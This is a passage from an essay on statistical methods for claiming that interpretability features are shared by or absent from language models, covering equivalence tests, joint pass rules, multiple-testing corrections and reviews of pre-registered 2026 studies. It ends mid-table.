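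A team that runs five searches should count how many planted features all five miss, because this directly measures how often the searches fail together. If the searches together find all 100 planted features, the 95% upper limit on that joint miss rate is about 3%. A team that was 90% sure the feature was present before searching could then still be up to 21% sure after all five searches fail to find it. To claim absence after expecting the feature so strongly, the team needs to test the searches on more planted features or get evidence from a different kind of search.

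### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose the team finds a candidate for the legal-language feature in the target model, but ablating it seems to do nothing. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of exactly zero. If they don't, the effect may be zero, or the experiment may be too noisy to detect a nonzero effect.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. The team sets a margin δ and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of +δ or more and the other to rule out an effect of −δ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the team concludes that the effect is negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ, since a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

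We define the effect as the candidate's ablation effect divided by the source model's, so 1 means the two are equal, and we set the margin at 0.10.

| Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | Not significant | Supports absence |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.13 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Significant | Real but negligible effect |

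The ordinary test doesn't distinguish between the first two experiments. If the true effect were exactly zero, the team would conclude absence 91% of the time in the first experiment, with its standard error of 0.03, but only about 2% of the time in the second, with its standard error of 0.06. Halving the second experiment's standard error would take roughly four times as many passages. Results like the one in the third row become common with large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used equivalence tests because, with over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant.

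The team should choose the margin based on how the result will be used. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people, recommends setting the margin in advance, in the units of the quantity compared. It also notes that an average of zero can hide effects that cancel out. For example, ablating the candidate might make the model worse on contracts and better on court rulings, so the team should register a separate test for each kind of text it cares about.

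Some studies choose the equivalence margin after seeing the results. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of seven percentage points after the researchers had seen the main outcomes. All five comparisons passed, and the researchers labelled the result exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same and calls these figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out effects above a certain size without showing that smaller effects are unimportant. It treats a null result with a wide bound as inconclusive. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins chosen after seeing the data. These tests can control the error rate, but they don't determine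 how small an effect must be to be unimportant.

An equivalence test also needs a valid positive control, because without one, even a precise null result could come from a faulty test. The ablation test on Pythia-410M in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had no valid positive control.

### Absent, uncommon or used differently

Showing that a feature is absent from a model requires only that model and a search with a known success rate on it. A model without the feature may still know the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress this about Llama, where they found no equivalent to a direction in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Their method is also better suited to finding differences than to proving them. In a test with 2,048 planted concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two artificial models, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts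 than an ordinary crosscoder but generally raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is the worse error. For a claim of absence, a false alarm is worse, because calling a shared concept exclusive means wrongly reporting that the other model lacks it.

Showing that most models in a population lack the feature requires testing many models and correcting for missed features. If every model had the legal-language feature but a single search missed it 30% of the time, 20 models would yield 14 matches on average. The rule that required 16 matches would then wrongly reject universality about three times in four. With a perfect search, five or fewer matches in 20 would be enough to reject the hypothesis that at least half of the population has the feature. With a 30% miss rate, it would take three or fewer.

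The feature may also be present but have a different use. The target model might have a feature that is active on the same legal passages but helps it keep a formal tone and barely affects legal vocabulary. To show this, the team needs a match that passes the threshold, a negligible effect on the outcome that the feature affects in the source model, and a clear effect on some other outcome. If the team finds no other effect, the model may not use the feature, or a backup component may be hiding its effect.

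### Claims that no experiment of a given kind can settle

No finite, noisy experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so a claim of absence needs a margin below which the effect counts as absent. Nor can any experiment show that a model has no representation of legal language at all. If a layer's activations still determine which words the model has read, some sufficiently complicated function of them will identify legal text, and an unlimited search will find it. Absence can therefore be tested only for a limited class of representations, such as single directions.

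A team can test a claim about a finite list by checking every item. *Same behavior, different mechanism* did this for the claim that no pair of attention heads is enough to carry an answer, with up to 165,600 pairs per model. The researchers accepted the claim only once the evidence against each pair had reached 20 to 1. They didn't need to correct for the number of pairs, because if some pair were sufficient, the claim could pass only if the evidence against that pair was misleading. A team can't check every direction in a layer this way, because there are infinitely many.

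More data also can't help when the information distance is zero, meaning the experiment gives identical results whether the claim is true or false. In one of the preprint's examples, an experimenter records all but two units of a small network. However long the recording, the data depend only on the product of two scores for how reliably the hidden units compute. If the product is zero, at least one hidden unit contributes only noise, but the experimenter can't tell which from the recordings. Intervening on one of the hidden units removes the ambiguity.

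## Combining the tests into one verdict

A team that runs all these tests on a feature will usually get mixed results. In one model, the top passages might match and the blind raters might agree, but the ablation might have half the predicted effect. In another, two raters might agree and one might not. If the team decides which results matter most after seeing them, it can again pick the verdict it prefers, which the earlier rules prevented. The plan therefore also needs a rule for combining the results into a verdict.

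### When every part has to pass

Suppose a team will say that a target model shares the legal-language feature only if four things are true: the top passages match, the features respond to the same property, ablation hurts predictions of legal text more than control ablations do, and the effect has the predicted size. The team tests each part at the 5% level, and all four tests must pass. If the claim is false, at least one part is false, and the team can accept the claim only if the test for that part passes by mistake. That happens at most 5% of the time, so the team doesn't need to correct for having run four tests.

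Requiring all four tests to pass is called an intersection-union test. Its p-value is the largest of the four p-values. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) discusses the method for trials that compare two versions of a drug. The US regulator accepts two versions as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 80% and 125%. This criterion requires two one-sided tests to pass, as does the equivalence test for a negligible ablation effect.

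The rule limits false positives only for claims that require every part to hold. If the team accepted a claim when at least one of four independent tests passed, it would accept a feature with nothing in common with the original 19% of the time.

Requiring every test to pass lowers power, the probability of detecting an effect that is really there. If four independent tests each detect a true effect 90% of the time, all four will pass 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. Joint power can be as high as 90% if the tests tend to succeed and fail together, but without independence it can also be as low as 60%. For a joint power of 80%, each of four independent tests needs a power of 0.8^(1/4), or about 95%. For a test based on an average over many passages, raising power from 90% to 95% takes roughly a quarter more passages.

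A failed joint test is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing, since a third of true claims would fail in this example.

### Testing many claims at once

The intersection-union rule covers one claim with several parts. A team that tests many features makes many claims, and some may pass by chance, as with Bugaud's 15 hypotheses. If 36 independent claims are all false and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 84%.

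The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of claims. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that a less strict rule gives the same protection. The team sorts its *n* p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/*n*, the next with 0.05/(*n* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose a team tests four features and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.060. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit for every p-value is 0.0125, so only one feature passes. With Holm's rule, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so three features pass.

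To see why this is safe, suppose that *m* of the *n* claims are false. There is at least a 95% chance that all *m* have p-values above 0.05/*m*. In that case, when the procedure reaches the first of them, it has accepted at most the *n* − *m* true claims, so the limit is no higher than 0.05/*m*. The claim's p-value is above that limit, so the procedure stops without accepting any false claim.

Holm's rule never accepts fewer claims than Bonferroni's. One of Holm's examples has ten possible effects, of which four are absent, four are very large (six standard errors) and two are moderate (three standard errors). Bonferroni's rule detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, compared with 57% for Holm's.

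Holm also points out that the procedure limits only the risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so accepting a null hypothesis is not a discovery. A feature that fails the correction is unconfirmed but may still be present.

### One survivor out of 36

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test* (Shan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses both rules together. Shan studied one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to name the next, previous or mirror-image item in a list of 16 numbers, 16 letters or 16 binary strings. Shan tested whether the internal difference between two operations carries over from one list to another. For the number 3, Shan took the model's activations when it was asked for the previous item and subtracted its activations when it was asked for the next item. Shan then added this difference to the activations while the model was finding the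 letter after "i". If the difference carries over, the model's answer should shift from "j" towards "h".

The plan listed 36 candidates, made up of two prompt wordings, three pairs of lists and six switches between operations. Each candidate had to pass 12 components, which were four measures of the effect in each direction between the lists and in both directions combined. The measures were:

- the raw shift towards the new answer
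- that shift as a share of the normal gap between the two answers
- how far this share exceeded the average for 32 random directions of equal length
- how far it exceeded the share for a deliberately wrong operation

Shan used the largest of each candidate's 12 p-values as its overall p-value, then applied Holm's correction to all 36 candidates. Any candidate whose questions the model answered too inaccurately for a causal test got a p-value of 1.

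Shan first ran the procedure on a construction set of inputs to choose the layers, then on a confirmation set held back until then. Five candidates passed on the construction set and three on the confirmation set, but only one passed on both. This was the switch from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, which had a p-value of 0.0002 on the confirmation set, or 0.007 after correction. The same switch in the other wording had a slightly smaller p-value on the confirmation set, but Shan did not count it because it had not passed on the construction set.

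The size of the family affected how many candidates passed. Two of the four candidates that dropped out had confirmation p-values of 0.003 and 0.011, which became 0.097 and 0.34 after correction for 36 candidates. If the plan had limited the confirmation family to the five candidates that passed in construction, three of the five would have passed under Holm's rule. It is too late to make that choice for this study, but another team could write it into its plan.

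The 12 passes out of 12 overstate the result, because the components only had to be above zero. The transferred difference closed 55% of the gap between the two answers, and the wrong operation closed about 29%. Roughly half of the effect was therefore not specific to the operation, and no component set a minimum for the specific part. The plan was also recorded in a private audit trail, not a public registry. Shan repeated the test with different software and got the same numbers, which checks the code but adds no new data. The study used only one model, so it provides no evidence about universality. A universality study could use the same design with held-out models as the confirmation set.

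### Verdicts with more than two levels

Pass or fail can be too coarse, and a team may want to register several possible verdicts. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category across Three Transcriptomic Foundation Models*, did this for Geneformer, scGPT and UCE, three models trained on gene activity in single cells. They tested whether these models' representations help to predict how strongly a cell reacts when researchers suppress one of its genes. The score was *R*², the share of variation that a predictor explains. They compared each model with a baseline built from plain gene activity, with random features of the same size, and with the model's own features shuffled between examples. They trained every predictor from five seeds and assigned the first verdict in this list that applied:

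| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Invalid | The shuffled features score within 0.020 of the model |
| Strong | The model beats the baseline by at least 0.020 and random features by at least 0.050, both on average and in at least four of five seeds |
| Capacity only, or ambiguous | Random features beat the baseline by at least 0.010 |
| Partial | The model beats the baseline or the random features on average |
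| None | Anything else |

All three models were rated "partial" on both data sets, which hides large differences between them. On one data set, Geneformer beat the baseline by 0.029 and cleared the required margin in three of the five seeds. A fourth seed missed the margin by 0.0025, and if it had passed, the verdict would have been "strong". On the same data, UCE scored 0.079 below the baseline but was still rated "partial" because it beat the random features. If the rule had said "and" instead of "or", the verdict for scGPT and UCE would have been "none" on both data sets. A team can find such problems before registering by working out the worst result that would still receive each verdict and checking whether the verdict's name fits that result.

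Shoeibi and Yousefi reported the result as a near miss. They also listed claims they would not make, including that the threshold should have been lower. They acknowledged that they registered the rule only for Geneformer and reused it for the other two models.

*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses levels that are easier to interpret because each is stricter than the one below. This preprint simulated the nerve circuits that move a fly's legs, using wiring diagrams from two flies. It compared how well opposing muscles alternate under the real wiring and in 30 rewired networks, in six families of five. The result was "strong" if the real network beat all 30 and exceeded every family's median by at least 0.15. It was "moderate" if the real network beat every network in at least five families and the median of all six. Everything else was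 "weak". The second fly had to reach at least "moderate" to count as a replication.

The first fly scored 0.31, against at most 0.14 for any rewired network, and reached "strong". The second scored 0.17, against at most 0.08, and reached "moderate" because its smallest margin over a family median was 0.134. The fixed margin was harder to meet for the second fly, whose scores were about half as large. The smallest margins were similar as a share of the real network's score, at 83% for the first fly and 77% for the second. A plan that covers several models should therefore state whether its margins are absolute or relative.

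Guan and colleagues call their pre-specification of these levels "only partly blind" because they had already scanned the first fly's real network and eight of its 30 rewired ones when they recorded the rules. They could have chosen 0.15 knowing that the first fly was likely to pass, so the second fly's result is the better test.

Neither scheme distinguishes an experiment that demonstrates absence from one that was too noisy to settle the question. A universality study should give these outcomes separate verdicts, "not shared" and "undecided".

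### A complete plan for an invented claim

The claim is that most models in a family share the legal-language feature and that it helps each of them predict legal text. The numbers in the plan are all illustrative, and the right-hand column describes what would justify each one.

| Part | Rule (illustrative numbers) | What would justify the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Models with the source model's architecture and training data, trained from new seeds | The use that the team has in mind for the result |
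| Held-out models | 20, trained after the team registers the plan, with two reserves for failed training runs | A calculation of power, as below |
| Match threshold | The best single feature from five SAEs shares more than 25 of the source feature's top 50 passages | At most 5% of features pass when the same search runs on models or SAEs with nothing to share, and nearly all known matches pass |
| Blind labels | At least two of three raters choose "same property" | The panel accepts none of 59 unmatched pairs, which puts its error rate below 5% |
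| Causal test, specificity | Ablation hurts legal predictions more than at least 96 of 100 control ablations do | An unrelated feature would pass just under 5% of the time (with 95 of 100, it would be 5.9%) |
| Causal test, size | The 90% interval for the effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times the source effect | The variation between two SAEs for the source model |
| Equivalence margin | The 90% interval for the best candidate's effect lies within ±10% of the source effect, after a search that includes combinations of up to five features | The smallest effect that would matter for the intended use |
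| Positive control | The search finds at least 95 of 100 planted features in each model | The miss rate that the "not shared" verdict can tolerate |

A model passes if it meets the match threshold, the label rule and both causal rules. It counts against the claim if its best candidate has a negligible effect by the equivalence margin and the search passed its positive control. A model that does neither is unclear. The team then takes the first verdict that applies:

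| Verdict | Rule (illustrative numbers) | What the team may write |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The positive control fails in five or more models, or the raters fail their control pairs | The test did not work |
| Shared | At least 16 of 20 models pass | Most models in this family share the feature |
| Not shared | At least 16 of 20 models count against the claim | Most models in this family have no feature that does this job |
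| Undecided | Anything else | The study does not settle the question |

The cut-off of 16 allows for mistakes in individual models. If only half of the family had the feature and 5% of the models without it passed by mistake, 16 or more models would pass about 1% of the time. If the team registered ten features instead of one, Holm's rule would set the first threshold for claims of sharing at 0.005, and the strongest feature would need 17 passes.

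Power is a bigger problem, because each model has to pass four tests and 16 models have to pass all of them. Suppose that every model in the family has the feature and the tests are independent. If each test detects the feature 90% of the time, the team has only a 13% chance of reaching the verdict "shared". That chance rises to 69% with a detection rate of 95%, and to 98% with a detection rate of 98%. Given how much SAEs differ between training runs, a 98% detection rate may not be achievable. The team could instead use 40 models and a cut-off of 28, which would raise the chance of a "shared" verdict at a 95% detection rate from 69% to about 97%. It should measure each test's detection rate on known matches before choosing the number of models and the cut-off.

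Statistics alone can't determine the 10% margin or the 5% error level. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, not just an inference, so it should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. For a simple trial, his method gave a substantially different result from the usual significance tests. Likewise, if a wrong "shared" verdict would do much more harm than an "undecided" one, the team should require more passes and give its reasons in the plan.

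### Three invented outcomes

| Outcome | Models that pass | Models that count against | Unclear | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 2 | Shared |
| B | 2 | 17 | 1 | Not shared |
| C | 13 | 1 | 6 | Undecided |

In outcome A, the raters reject the match in one model, and the estimated effect in another is only 0.4 times the source effect. The verdict is still "shared", with a 95% lower bound of 72% on the proportion of models that would pass. The team may not claim that all models have the feature, or that models trained on other data have it.

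In outcome B, the search finds no matching feature in 11 of the 17 models. In the other six, a feature is active on the same passages and the raters label it as the same property, but ablating it has almost no effect on legal predictions. A study that stopped after the match score and the labels would have counted these six as successes. If the search makes no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share of models that use such a feature for legal predictions is 34%. The team should publish the split between the 11 models and the six, because a missing feature and an unused one require different follow-up studies.

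Outcome C is the most tempting to reinterpret. In four of the six unclear models, the interval for the effect extends to about 0.45, just below the limit of 0.5. If the team lowered the limit to 0.45, it would have 17 passes and could report that the feature is shared. The plan doesn't allow this, and 13 passes are compatible with a true share as low as 44%. The team should also expect about 13 passes if every model has the feature and each test misses it 10% of the time, because only 66% of the 20 models would then pass. More analysis of the same models can't reliably distinguish these explanations, because the team has now seen the results. The team could use the positive controls to find out which test misses the most true matches, improve that test, and register a new plan for 20 models that it hasn't trained yet.

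## Pre-registered studies so far and the objections to them

Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to register criteria before seeing the data. Five studies from 2026, four preprints and one informal project by a single researcher, show what researchers do when a criterion fails. None tests whether a named feature in one model has a match in another, but a universality study could go wrong in the same ways.

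### A measure with a hidden baseline

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied feature absorption, where an SAE learns one direction for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate directions for apple, banana and pear. They derived when this should happen. Suppose *k* members of a family are present at once, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each member, it reconstructs the input perfectly but pays a sparsity penalty of λ*k*. If it uses only the shared direction, it pays λ plus a reconstruction error of α²*k*. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

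λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1).

Families for which this threshold is higher should show less absorption. To test this on Pythia-160M, they took 50 families of four to ten words from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They estimated each family's threshold by substituting the family's size, *K*, for *k*. The absorption score was the share of a family's prompts on which the same SAE feature was the most active. Under the registered rule, the prediction would pass if the rank correlation between threshold and score was −0.6 or lower, and would be falsified if it was above −0.3. The plan is in a supplementary file with four dated amendments, one of which replaced the original model, Gemma-2-2B, because of its licence.

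The correlation was +0.41. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a chance baseline in the score. If every word in a family has its own feature, a family of four scores 1/4 and a family of ten scores 1/10. The factor *K*/(*K* − 1) is also larger for the small family (1.33 against 1.11). Small families therefore get a higher score and a higher predicted threshold, which produces a positive correlation even if the SAE absorbs nothing.

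The prediction still fails with a corrected baseline, because the correlations fall to about zero instead of becoming negative. Zhang and colleagues found that a related prediction, which didn't depend on family size, also failed. They leave open whether the theory applies to real SAEs under a corrected score. A replication they added by amendment gave correlations of +0.12 on Pythia-160M and +0.49 on Pythia-410M. They write that controlling for family size changed these correlations by at most 0.05 and also that it eliminated the signal, which can't both be true of a correlation of 0.49.

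They counted the registered test as failed but kept the theory. Using the same 50 families, they developed a new measure of how closely the SAE's directions match the parent concept and its children, then froze it and applied it to new families of constant size. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families didn't reproduce them. This is a sound way to recover from a failed test, but the new test covers less of the theory. When family size is constant, the predicted threshold varies only with α², so the result provides little evidence about the *k*/(*k* − 1) part of the formula. The abstract reports the new correlations but not the failed one, which appears in the main text and an appendix.

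### A control that failed its own check

Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, trained transformers that send each piece of evidence to one of several hundred slots in a library. Xun claimed that a model will sort evidence into slots by type if its training includes labels for the types. Xun measured the sorting as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

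An earlier version of the analysis found significant sorting in data that contained none, because of a leak in the step that aggregated the results. Xun fixed the leak and added a rule that the claim would be suspended if any control model trained without type labels had a *z*-score outside the range −2 to 2. At 22.6 million parameters, the two controls scored 0.21 and 0.14. At 125 million, one control scored 2.38, so Xun suspended the claim.

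The plan prescribed diagnostic checks for this situation. An untrained model and five runs with shuffled labels all stayed within the limits, so the pipeline seemed to work, and the control really did sort evidence slightly by type. Xun then changed the question from whether sorting appears only with labels to whether labels increase it. Each of three labelled models had to beat each of two controls by a *z*-score of at least 3. Five of the six comparisons passed, but the other reached only 2.68, so the test failed. The plan allowed only one replication, with new seeds and four times as many queries, and it passed all nine criteria.

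The controls in the replication scored 7.58 and 10.88, far outside the original limits. Part of the increase comes from using more queries, which makes the test more sensitive. But the controls also showed 40% to 50% as much sorting as the labelled models did on average. The replication supports the revised claim that labels increase sorting, and it contradicts the original assumption that sorting doesn't occur without them. Xun acknowledges this and describes the shift in the controls as a finding.

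### Registered and later analyses in one paper

Jiang and Zhang found that two nearly separate sets of heads in Mamba-2 both mattered at the start of a text. They had registered a grid of 12,096 interventions and their main predictions. They ran half of the grid, since the plan let them postpone two of the four tasks. They also added a comparison with Pythia and a retrieval test, and recorded both in timestamped amendments before running them. Their appendix on pre-registration doesn't name a public registry.

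Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four other measures would largely pick out the same units as their own, with a Jaccard index above 0.4. The values were 0.07 to 0.15, against about 0.05 by chance. They also predicted a negative correlation between two of the measures, but it met their threshold in only two of seven models. They kept their own measure and concluded that the choice of measure determines which units count. That is reasonable, but their definition of the phenomenon now depends on a measure that the others don't support.

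The appendix also lists the analyses added during revision, including the one that split the two sets of heads into shared and unshared parts. That analysis is the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The effects are large and the claim could still be right, but it is not a confirmed prediction and still needs to be tested on new models.

### A scorecard for sign errors

Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, examined calculations in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus and does the rest correctly. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and directions, and kept 2,253 for testing. For each of five models, they committed a plan with six predictions to a git repository between 31 August and 15 September 2026. Roughly, the predictions were:

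1. The model settles on the sign in its late layers.
2. Certain named layers push towards the sign that the model writes.
3. One direction separates plus from minus.
4. Removing that direction weakens the wrong sign.
5. The same signal affects correct answers in a stated way.
6. Steering reverses wrong signs, while a random direction doesn't.

| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Missed | No verdict |
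|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In total, 23 of 29 predictions were confirmed, including one for Llama that Agarwal and colleagues label exploratory. One verdict is missing because they withdrew the threshold before measuring anything. The most impressive result is for Phi, where they predicted that steering would mostly fail even though the model settles on the sign just as late as the others. Steering reversed 6 of 145 signs (4.1%).

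The total is hard to interpret because each model had its own thresholds. The prediction that steering works in Gemma required it to reverse at least 5% of the errors, while the prediction that it doesn't work in Phi allowed up to 10%, so a rate of 7% would have confirmed either one. The labels are also inconsistent. At the main layers of both Qwen and Gemma, plus and minus fell in the opposite order from the one predicted, but this counts as a miss for Qwen and a near miss for Gemma.

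The paper also contradicts itself about Gemma's layers. The main text says that the team used the first batch of cases to freeze its choice of layers 58 and 60. The appendix says that the team froze layers 55 and 58, and that the test cases later pointed to 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, the steering results for Gemma in the main text come from layers that the team chose with the help of the test data. The scorecard doesn't have this problem if, as the appendix says, it uses the frozen layers throughout.

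### Two failures on small transformers

In the informal project, a researcher trained transformers with up to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data. The researcher hypothesized that a model represents a property of its input only if it needs that property to predict the next token, and committed predictions for two of the seven kinds to a public repository before training the models.

The first test concerned paths through mazes. The next step depends on the current position and the goal, so predicting it shouldn't require information about where the path began. The researcher predicted that a classifier using the model's activations would identify the starting cell at most 10 percentage points more accurately than one using an untrained model's activations. The gap was 15 points. The researcher then revised the hypothesis to allow for attention carrying early tokens forward whether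 or not the model needs them.

The second test used web server logs. As the revised hypothesis predicted, the model represented the size of the first request. But it also represented a running count of large responses, which the hypothesis had ruled out, with a gap of 22 points even after a correction for position in the log. The researcher dropped the general hypothesis and kept only the part about early tokens, the largest retreat from an original claim in the five studies. The researcher gave the remaining part about a 40% chance of passing its next serious test.

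### Arbitrary thresholds and early science

A common objection is that registered thresholds are arbitrary. Qwen passed one of its tests with 90 of 147 cases (61%) against a threshold of 60%, and would have failed with two fewer. Jiang and Zhang registered a rule for deciding whether a gate's values form two clusters. The rule required three of four statistical tests to agree in at least half of the cases. In the largest Mamba-2 model, 87% of cases passed. If the rule had required all four tests to agree, only 42% would have passed and the prediction would have failed for that model.

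The objection holds for results close to a threshold, which is a good reason to publish the measured value next to the verdict. It matters much less for results like Zhang and colleagues' +0.41, which would have failed under any rule that required a negative correlation. Even an arbitrary threshold prevents researchers from choosing a more convenient one later. Zhang and colleagues had also fixed layer 6 in advance for their main test. At layer 11, the same score gave a correlation of −0.35, which would have counted as partial support under their rule, so a team free to choose its layer could have reported a much better result.

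Another objection is that interpretability is too young for fixed plans, since researchers don't yet know what to measure. But registration doesn't stop anyone from exploring. Jiang and Zhang's most interesting result came from an analysis they hadn't planned, and they could report it honestly because the paper separates planned from unplanned analyses. The objection does have some merit when researchers register too soon. Zhang and colleagues used up a registered test on a score with a flaw that a short simulation would have revealed.

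### What a private log or a commit can prove

Xun's criteria were in the author's own archive, with files linked by hashes. As with the electricity-price forecasts, the hashes don't prove when the files were written. Xun also used MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. A git commit by itself isn't much better evidence of the date, because Git records whatever date the author's computer supplies, and authors can rewrite a repository's history before they publish it.

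One reply is that researchers who wrote their plans after seeing the results would be unlikely to include so many predictions that failed. The failures are fair evidence of honesty in the maze project and in Gemma's row of the scorecard, but this argument doesn't apply to a study in which every prediction succeeds. A free public registry is still the better remedy.

Even a registry can't show that researchers hadn't already run the experiment. All of Zhang and colleagues' experiments took less than two hours on one graphics card, which is short enough to run before registering. Agarwal and colleagues included the test cases in the commits that froze their plans, so the models had already written those solutions and only the internal measurements remained. Training the held-out models after registration solves this. A team can prove it did so by registering a plan to take its seeds from a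 public lottery draw the following week, and others can check by retraining one of the models.

### Criteria that cannot fail

Like Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's limit of 32 directions, some other registered criteria couldn't fail. Xun registered that the model's library would return exactly to its earlier state after an edit was undone, and it did so in all 1,250 trials per seed. The software stores and restores that state, so only a programming error could have caused a failure, and Xun acknowledges that the property holds by construction. McCann says the same about several of his criteria. Such checks help find bugs, but readers who count how many criteria a study passed may mistake these passes for discoveries.

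Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the chance baseline pushed their score away from the predicted result. A trial run on artificial data can expose both problems if the data include cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. The plan can then separately list any criterion meant only to check the software.

### Severity according to Popper and Mayo

Lakens and colleagues have justified pre-registration in psychology on the grounds that it lets others judge how severe a test was, meaning how capable it was of exposing a false claim. Rubin (2025) raises a more fundamental objection in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, arguing that whether it does so depends on whose idea of severity one uses.

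The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test if it probably would have failed had it been false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including unreported choices, so a test is less severe if a team tries several analyses and reports only the one that passes. Rubin accepts that a registered plan can help, because readers can compare it with the paper and spot such choices.

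Karl Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

severity = *p*(*e* | *h*, *b*) / *p*(*e* | *b*)

Here *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge that everyone accepts for the test. If 16 matches in 20 models have a probability of 0.8 when a feature is universal and 0.1 on background knowledge alone, the severity is 8. The formula does not include what the researchers tried first or hoped to find, so a registered plan does not affect the calculation.

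Popper required tests to be sincere attempts at refutation. Rubin explains that this requirement concerns the test rather than the researchers' state of mind. The evidence should be improbable given background knowledge, and the test should compare the hypothesis with an accepted rival that makes a different prediction. Other scientists can judge from the published argument whether a test meets both conditions. Popper also expected individual scientists to be biased towards their own theories, and relied on their colleagues for criticism.

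A defender of pre-registration could answer that colleagues can't criticise analyses they never hear about. If a team hides nine failed analyses, critics will treat the tenth as stronger evidence than it is. They can still repeat the experiment, as Popper would probably have advised. Researchers studying universality can satisfy both philosophers by registering their analysis and naming a rival hypothesis, such as that models share a group of directions but no single feature.

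Rubin's other argument applies even on Mayo's account. Supporters of pre-registration often call it "a plan, not a prison" and let researchers depart from the plan when the data show part of it was unsuitable. Rubin points out that Mayo's severity depends on how often the procedure would go wrong over many repetitions. If researchers may change the analysis in response to each sample, nobody knows how many changes those repetitions would include, so the error rate is unknown. A registered test that allows such changes is then no easier to judge than an unregistered one.

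This is a good argument against changing a rule and applying it to the same data, but it has less force against the changes in these studies. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew Gemma's threshold before they had any measurements. Xun did react to the data, as did Zhang and colleagues, but both then froze the new rule and tested it on new models or new word families. Readers can judge those later tests separately if the paper also reports the failure that led to them.

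### Other remedies

Pre-registration is only one way to make results more trustworthy, and each alternative catches different mistakes.

Independent replication doesn't require readers to trust the date on anyone's plan. The corrections in the dispute over group multiplication came from other teams that trained new networks and examined them differently, without any registered plan. Replication also takes little compute for small models. But it can repeat a flaw in the measure, as happened when Zhang and colleagues applied their score to a larger Pythia model. A replicating team should therefore check the measure as well as rerun the code.

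In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers have results and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013. The format provides an outside record of the date and removes much of the incentive to get a positive result. Reviewers might also have noticed that Zhang and colleagues' score depended on family size. Xun compares the hash-linked archive to a registered report, but no journal had approved the plan. The main disadvantage is delay, since a review can take months and the models may be out of date by then.

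Continuous collaborative review is faster. Other researchers comment on the hypotheses, code and results throughout a project instead of waiting for the finished paper. They would have a good chance of finding a leak like the one in Xun's early pipeline. But reviewers who have watched the results come in are no longer independent, and their advice can lead to more changes after the fact. A team could use this kind of review while it develops its measure and stop when it freezes the plan.

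Finally, a team can run every reasonable analysis and report how many support the claim, as Simmons and colleagues recommend for existing data. The two teams that disagreed about the legal-language feature would publish results for all 32 combinations of their five choices. However, the analyses can share a flaw. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of estimating the family direction, and all three gave a positive correlation because each included the same baseline. The count is most informative when the analyses use different measures, not just different settings.

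## What safety uses of interpretability need from these tests

Developers often replace language models, and a safety team would like to keep the tools it built on the old model's internals. Whether it can depends on the tool, because each kind of reuse relies on a different similarity between the models. The table covers four tools, including the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as deception from a model's activations.

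| What the team reuses | Sameness it assumes | Test that would justify reuse | Cost of a false "shared" | Cost of a false "not shared" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
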